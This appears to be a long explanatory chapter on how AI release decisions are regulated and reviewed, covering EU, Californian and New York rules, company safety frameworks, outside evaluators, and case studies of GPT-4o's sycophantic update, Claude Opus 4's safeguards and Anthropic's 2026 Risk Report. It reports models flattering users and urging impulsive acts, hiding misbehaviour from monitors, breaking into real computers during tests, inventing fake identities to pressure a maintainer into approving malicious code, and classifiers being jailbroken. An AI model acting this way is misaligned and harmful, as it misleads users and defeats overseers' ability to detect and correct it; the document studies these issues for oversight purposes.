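With the board's consent, a reviewer can plant an error in a draft safety case, such as a result copied from an older model. If three people approve the draft, and each had a one in two chance of noticing the error by reading properly, all three would miss it one time in eight. One missed error therefore proves little, but if they miss four in a row, the most likely explanation is that nobody is reading the drafts. The reviewer must correct the errors before anyone relies on the document.

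### The case for regulating AI this way

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that management-based regulation suits AI because AI models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to write fixed rules for all of them. The title compares fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if somebody knows in advance where the road goes, and management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person keeps hold of it. A developer would be free to choose its methods but would have to keep looking for dangers, document them and respond to them for as long as people use the model.

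Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her, and the human monitor was reportedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. They would set stricter requirements for systems that could do serious harm or have caused trouble before, such as more frequent monitoring or even government approval of the safety plan. They would also keep some fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring chatbots to offer a crisis hotline to users who ask how to harm themselves.

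They accept that firms may follow required procedures without taking them seriously, and that regulators would need audits and access to information about how developers trained and ran their models. Several governments have begun to write such requirements into law. How well the approach works will depend on conditions that food plants met better than AI developers do.

The case for leaving the planning to firms depends on their understanding their own risks better than the regulator does. A chicken processor knows that *Salmonella* is dangerous and that heat kills it. An AI developer knows its model better than any official does, but it may have no reliable way to tell whether the model would commit sabotage. Requiring a plan cannot produce knowledge that nobody has, but it can make the developer admit what it doesn't know and pay for research.

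The regulator must also be able to judge the plan. The USDA struggled to find inspectors who understood bacteria, a subject that universities had taught for a century. Specialists in AI sabotage are much rarer, and the companies they would inspect can pay them more than a government can. Without these specialists, a regulator would probably check whether the developer followed its plan and miss what the plan left out.

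Meat regulators could test for *Salmonella* to see whether safety planning was helping. For rare AI harms, the nearest equivalent is a count of near misses, such as attempted sabotage in tests, but the developer controls both the tests and the reports. A regulator could reduce that problem by running some of the tests itself on several companies' models. It could then notice if a developer's own tests found far fewer problems than the regulator's did.

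AI also fits the condition about differences between firms less well than Coglianese and Crum suggest. The uses of AI vary widely, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods. A regulator could reasonably give all of them a few specific rules, such as a required test for sabotage, alongside a general duty to manage risk. It would have to revise those rules often because the technology changes so fast.

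Finally, continuous oversight requires control over the model, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. The regulator would therefore have to examine the developer's oversight plan and the evidence behind it before the weights are published.

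## What AI laws and company frameworks require before a release

Until recently, AI developers did not have to tell outsiders how they had decided to release a model. Laws in Europe and the United States now require them to disclose some of this information, and companies have promised to disclose more. A process duty requires a developer to take certain steps before it decides, such as testing for a particular danger. A result duty forbids it to cause a certain harm or to take too great a risk of causing one. A disclosure duty requires it to tell a regulator or the public what it did. Most current requirements concern process or disclosure, and very few let anyone outside the company prevent a release.

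### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act gives little detail on how to assess that risk, so the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

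The safety and security chapter comes closer than any other current rule to regulating the release decision itself. A developer that has signed it must:

1. consider at least four dangers, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation
2. test the model for them, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff
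3. compare the results with limits that it has defined and justified, leaving a margin for error
4. go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable
5. give the Commission's AI Office a report on its reasoning by the time the model goes on the market.

The developer sets the limits in the fourth step, so although the step resembles a duty to achieve a result, a company with generous limits could follow the code and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office can object to the limits, but the developer does not need its approval and may send the report on the day of the release. The developer also does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

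The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can be effective for a hosted model, but a recall achieves little once the weights are public.

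### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. By the time they release a new model, developers must also publish a summary of the assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger.

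SB 53 does not specify which tests developers must run or how much risk is too much. Its strongest provision requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which lets California's attorney general enforce promises that used to be voluntary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to promise little as well as to keep the promises they make.

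Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objected that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. A reviewer should check which document contains a promise, because the state may be able to enforce only one of them.

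New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 included a duty about results, which barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

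The ban would have been hard to apply before a release because nobody knows how likely the worst harms are. To decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", a court would probably have examined the developer's tests and reasoning, much as courts do in negligence cases. But unlike the amended law, the ban would have let the state act against a developer that faithfully followed a bad framework.

| Law or code | Process | Result | Disclosure |
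|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Test for four dangers and compare the results with set limits | Release only if the risks are acceptable by the developer's own limits | Report to the AI Office by the release date, and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Write a framework and follow it | None | Publish the framework and a summary of each model's risk assessments, and report incidents |
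| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Write a framework and follow it | None, after the amendments | Publish the framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |

### Voluntary agreements with the White House

The US federal government has relied on agreements with companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order soon afterwards directed agencies to define a class of "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government confidential access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

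On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers, all of them process duties: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) is more skeptical, summarizing part of the terms as "police yourselves".

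The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before those standards are settled. A reviewer who receives an early audit report should check which standard the auditor used and who wrote that standard.

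The Accord's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but no fine. The Accord could still help a reviewer inside a company, such as a director, who can now ask why the promised auditor has not seen a particular test.

### How three companies reach a decision

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, so a reviewer has to read the frameworks too. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm without stronger safeguards. Staff test each new model against the thresholds, and senior people decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The table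 shows the basic arrangements that three companies set out in 2025, though they have since changed some details.

| Company | Main thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make weapons of mass destruction or to automate AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
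| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate |

Everyone in the last column works for the company or sits on its board, so a reviewer should look for the specific conflicts of interest that would make a court stricter. Some frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A company cannot break a promise to consider something, so a reviewer should set these phrases aside before checking whether the company kept its promises.

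When tests cannot rule out that a model has passed a threshold, companies usually add safeguards as a precaution and release the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company could rule out that its model would give someone with little expertise serious help in making a biological weapon.

Precautionary safeguards make sense against misuse, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens works whether or not the model knows the answers. They are less convincing against sabotage, where the main safeguard is a monitor. A developer may know as little about how well the monitor would catch a scheming model as about whether the model is scheming. For RobotCorp's coding agent, adding a monitor after an inconclusive test would help only if someone had also tested the monitor.

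### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping its commitment to hold back or pause a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and what it is doing about the risks.

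This makes a reviewer's job harder. Under the old policy, a reviewer could check whether the required safeguards were in place, and if they clearly weren't, the model should not be released. Now the reviewer has to decide whether a long argument about risk is convincing. The company might not have kept the old promise under pressure, since it could have rewritten its policy the week before a launch, just as it did in February, but it would at least have had to do so publicly.

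Nine months later, Anthropic held back models without being bound by the commitment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, and was waiting for better filters against misuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

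The hold is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety. But Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary, so Anthropic can end the hold whenever it likes. A reviewer should ask which test the filters have to pass before releases resume, and whether anyone wrote that test down in advance.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It would use safety cases and require one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review could be especially useful because a model could commit sabotage inside the company before it reaches any customer. OpenAI could show that models can fail these reviews by publishing how many its reviewers sent back and what had to change.

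### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. The jobs of these "embedded evaluators" are to check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. They do not approve releases and cannot stop them.

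METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on terms that have varied a lot. It described three sets of terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms for the embedded team.

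| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public facts about how staff used and monitored them | Remove its own non-public information or quietly leave the pilot, but not veto the final report |
| Review of a Risk Report section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
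| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Performance data, computing and staffing figures, staff surveys, and interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could say that it had done so |
| Embedded team of six, from October 2026 | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk staff | Redact narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, but not veto publication |

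OpenAI followed more cautiously on November 16, signing agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Can evaluators check a company that let them in?

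The best argument for embedding evaluators is that they can see a decision while the company is making it, so they avoid hindsight bias and don't have to rely on records that people tidied up afterwards. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Outside reviewers have also found faults with less access. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's case relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, vague questions and framing. In November METR agreed that the risks from the models of July 2026 were low but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated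 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Critics argue that evaluators cannot properly check a company whose permission they need. METR's account of its early 2026 pilot lends support to this criticism. METR let companies leave without explanation because it depends on good relationships with them. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions and deserves credit for being open about the pressure, but readers cannot know what the report would have contained without it.

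*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR spent 11 weeks on the November assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but never had unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public can therefore see that evidence is missing, but has to trust METR about what it showed.

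To limit evaluators' dependence on AI companies, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or rely on it financially or operationally. This addresses money, but METR also needs access to unreleased models, which only the companies can grant. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the government, so a bank cannot remove them, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR has no such protection from removal and no such authority over AI companies.

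Even fully independent evaluators would face another problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet, because companies don't make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that other researchers can debate it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution, in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

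The critics are right that these evaluators cannot hold an unwilling company to account. If Anthropic wanted to hide something serious, it could restrict METR's access or end the arrangement. The evaluators are still valuable when a company is willing but overconfident, which was the problem in the Nimrod case.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Making access a legal duty would be part of the remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of the most capable models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the details. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers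 they license would examine the models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this waiting period as an experiment.

The most important proposal for a reviewer would let the government, following a defined procedure, block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power, although he thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. Courts would presumably review these decisions, so "hard look" review of an agency's reasons could become directly relevant to AI.

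It is less clear what Anthropic would accept in an actual bill. Calvin complained that a draft Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better. In November he wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Congress has not passed any of this, so a reviewer cannot enforce the principles.

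### Which requirements would catch a bad decision

Suppose the company that supplies RobotCorp's coding agent plans to release it next week without ever testing it for sabotage. The table shows what would happen under each requirement, assuming it applies to the supplier.

| Requirement | Could it stop the release? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own review | Yes | Catch the missing test, if the people in charge look for it and are willing to delay |
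| EU duty to test for loss of control | Only if the company obeys it | Give the AI Office grounds to demand the test, fine the company or order a withdrawal after the release |
| SB 53's published framework and summary | No | Let outsiders notice the gap, and let the state impose a fine if the framework had promised the test |
| Audits under the White House Accord | Not by any legal power | Report the gap to the company, if the new standards cover such tests |
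| Embedded evaluators | No | Probably notice the gap, warn the company and publish the warning |
| Incident reports | No | Record the sabotage once somebody has discovered it |

A missing test is also the easiest fault to catch. If the supplier ran the test, got a worrying result and explained it away, SB 53 would require it to publish a summary, but a short summary could make a weak explanation look reasonable. The AI Office would receive a fuller account and could ask for more, though perhaps only after customers had started using the agent. Embedded evaluators would have the best chance of seeing the explanation, and any staff objections, before the release.

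Reviewers can therefore demand different things today, depending on who they are. A director can ask for everything and vote to delay the release. The AI Office can demand documents and act on them, usually after the release. RobotCorp has only the published summary and whatever its contract provides, so it should ask for the sabotage results before it signs.

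## Three AI release decisions reviewed step by step

The steps so far fit into one checklist. Before judging the company, reviewers decide how much they can learn from the outcome and how strict to be. They then ask five questions about what the company did and grade each one as met, partly met, not met, or not knowable from outside.

| Item | Question |
|---|---|
| Result | How much can the outcome so far reveal about the care behind the decision? |
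| Strictness | Could the harm be permanent or fall on strangers, and did the deciders have a specific conflict of interest? |
| Evidence | Did the deciders have tests that could have revealed the main danger? |
| Objections | Did serious doubts reach the deciders, and did they answer them? |
| Options | Did they compare realistic alternatives to a full release? |
| Rule | Did they choose by a rule that they had set beforehand and could defend? |
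| Power to refuse | Could a bad finding have stopped or changed the release? |

Outsiders will often have to write "not knowable", because a company that publishes nothing about objections, for example, may still have answered them well. A director can ask for the records, though, and should change the grade to "not met" if the company has none. Nobody should add the grades up, because a good list of options cannot make up for a missing test.

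### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

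A week after the launch, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained what its staff had known beforehand. The model had done well on the company's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

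Flattery shows up in everyday conversations, so OpenAI had clear results within three days. Those results are good evidence that the tests were inadequate, but weaker evidence that anyone was careless. A small update that OpenAI could reverse would normally need only a light review. This one needed a stricter review because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice, and someone in a mental health crisis could act on bad advice before the company withdrew the update. A reviewer should at least apply the test from *Bolitho* and ask why OpenAI expected its checks to catch the important errors.

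Hindsight distorts the testers' doubts more than any other part of the story. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers' impressions. That is easy to say now that everyone knows the testers had noticed a real problem. A fair reviewer would ask how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong. If they said so about every second update, OpenAI could not have cancelled a launch each time.

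A better criticism, which does not depend on hindsight, is that OpenAI treated the good A/B result as reassuring when it was, if anything, a slight warning. The test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Suppose one update in ten makes a model noticeably more flattering, and that users like 90 per cent of the flattering updates and 70 per cent of the others. A good A/B result would then raise the chance that an update is flattering from 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

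OpenAI also had a specific reason to check for flattery this time. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then relied on approval to evaluate a model it had trained to win approval, and anyone who knew both facts could have seen the problem before the launch.

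| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Not met | OpenAI had no release test for a danger that its staff had already discussed |
| Objections | Partly met | The deciders knew that testers had doubts, but launched without finding out what lay behind them |
| Options | Partly met | A small trial came first, but OpenAI then describes a choice between launching and withholding, when a few days of extra testing would have cost little |
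| Rule | Not knowable from outside | OpenAI has not said whether it had a rule for cases in which testers and measurements disagreed |
| Power to refuse | Partly met | Safety findings could block a launch, but problems with the model's personality did not formally count |

OpenAI has since changed its process. It promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates early. In June 2026 it also described a method for predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its use in about 1.3 million conversations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The method cannot detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than roughly 1 in 200,000 messages, so it could easily miss rare sabotage, though it should catch widespread flattery.

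### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A month later, Anthropic faced a more dangerous uncertainty when it could not tell whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed stronger safeguards. Its safety policy required these safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that a later one might. It released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards in place on May 22, 2025.

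In its report on the decision, Anthropic said that Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks that stand in for weapons work. The model's system card describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. This evidence was only suggestive, because each group had only about ten people and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

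The absence of a known attack since then is almost no evidence about whether the decision was sound, because such attacks are very rare whatever developers do. The review should be strict, at the "hard look" level, because the victims would be strangers, and although Anthropic could switch the model off, anyone who had learned from it how to grow a pathogen would still know how.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to add safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold, because its tests gave grounds for thinking that the chance was more than slight. Suppose the extra computing and the refusals of harmless questions count as 5 points of harm, and a dangerous model would do 200 points of harm without the safeguards and 20 with them. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5/180, or about 2.8 per cent.

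This justifies adding the safeguards, but releasing the model needs a separate argument. Suppose the release is worth 25 points after paying for the safeguards and before counting any harm, and withholding the model is worth 0. If the safeguards reduce the harm from a dangerous model to 20 points, releasing it is better than withholding it even if it is certain to be dangerous. If they reduce the harm only to 100 points, releasing it is worse once the chance that it is dangerous passes 25 per cent. When a company cannot find out how dangerous its model is, the decision depends mostly on how well it has tested its safeguards.

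Anthropic had tested the safeguards, with mixed results. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that block dangerous questions and answers. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got past every level of an earlier version, and one of them found a method that worked on all the questions. Anthropic kept improving the system. In its announcement of the safeguards, it described this as a benefit of using them early, since it could refine the protections before it was certain to need them.

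On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by some insiders with access to the systems that process the model's weights. Critics pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, but it had not published what those safeguards would be. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise. A reviewer should have asked whether Anthropic could have met the security standard as it stood before May 14, although neither change shows that the release was unsafe.

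| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Met | Anthropic tested both the model and the safeguards, and admitted that the results did not settle the question |
| Objections | Not knowable from outside | The public account does not reveal who disagreed or how the deciders answered |
| Options | Partly met | Anthropic compared levels of safeguards, but gave outsiders little sense of whether it had considered waiting for clearer tests |
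| Rule | Partly met | The published policy allowed more protection than the evidence strictly required, but Anthropic changed the security standard days before the launch |
| Power to refuse | Partly met | The policy barred a release without the required safeguards, but the company could rewrite the policy |

The drawbacks of this caution are hard to quantify. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, an early version of the classifiers needed 23.7 per cent more computing and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei counts the biological safeguards among the steps that were very costly to Anthropic commercially, but gives no figure. Refusals also hinder biologists with legitimate questions.

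A serious gap came to light 15 months later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Outsiders could not have known this in May 2025, so it does not change the grades. But it shows that a reviewer inside the company should have asked at the time for a list of every route by which anyone could reach the model, and for evidence that the filters worked on each.

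Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to hold back a model that lacked the required safeguards, although in November 2026 it chose to hold back new models until its misuse filters improved. It has also revised its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on August 14, 2026, covers the company's models as of July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff already relied heavily on Model 2 to write software and produce training data, so the report concerns internal as well as external deployment.

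The longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic asked whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. It divided its answer into eight claims.

| What Anthropic assessed | Its judgement |
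|---|---|
| Strong ability to defeat the company's oversight in secret | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment it already knows about | Low |
| Severe unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| Stopping a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in some situations | Likely |
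| Stopping a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that affects behaviour everywhere | Somewhat likely |
| Whether its list of dangers is good enough | Sufficient |
| Risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model | Low |

Most of the argument depends on the claim about secret abilities, because a clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can hide its misbehaviour. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned before monitoring begins, and monitoring then finds nothing suspicious. If Anthropic's monitoring would have caught a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the model is so good at hiding that monitoring would have caught it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 4.5 per cent.

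Anthropic acknowledged this weakness, listing among its limitations that models might be better at hiding than it believed and might recognise tests more often. It also disclosed mistakes that made the problem worse, several of which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, AI agents ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. In another, Anthropic exposed the models' written reasoning to grading during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, so researchers learn less from reading it.

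The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but somebody had mistakenly connected the models to the real internet.

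A reviewer has to check what Anthropic knew at each point. It disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, in time for the report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company identified a fourth in August, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The fourth incident cannot count against a conclusion Anthropic reached before finding it, but the reviewer can still ask whether the search was good enough. Anthropic also had not yet examined the transcripts of a British government test in which Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. It knew this when it published, so the reviewer can fairly count the omission against its conclusion.

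### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the risk was low, but for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

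Independent evidence supported METR's reason. In June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, but the model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that a more confident conclusion would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

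For this review, METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did not use it. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a harsh judgement of its work appear intact, but METR might have found more with better access.

### METR's review of the automated research argument

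The Risk Report also considers whether AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose the ability to control it. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold that its models would cross if progress became twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In the public version, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the internal version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the internal indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic disclosed some of its doubt by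 saying publicly that it was less confident than before, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

In November METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little. If the estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic believed the estimate was more likely too high, which would reduce this chance somewhat, but not enough to rule out a true figure above 2.

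In 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. In 2026, it reported that a threshold had not been met even though it thought a crossing was plausible. The 2025 approach makes more sense for the 2026 threshold too, because an early warning should come before anyone is sure.

Anthropic has a partial defence, because it was already taking one of the precautions that crossing the research threshold would have required. On February 10, 2026, it admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It did not want to rely on those judgements alone, so when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every later model that was clearly more capable. This makes the disputed label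 less important than it looks. But Anthropic also revised the threshold between the February and August reports, so a reviewer should ask whether the new version was easier to stay below.

### What METR could check, and what readers can check

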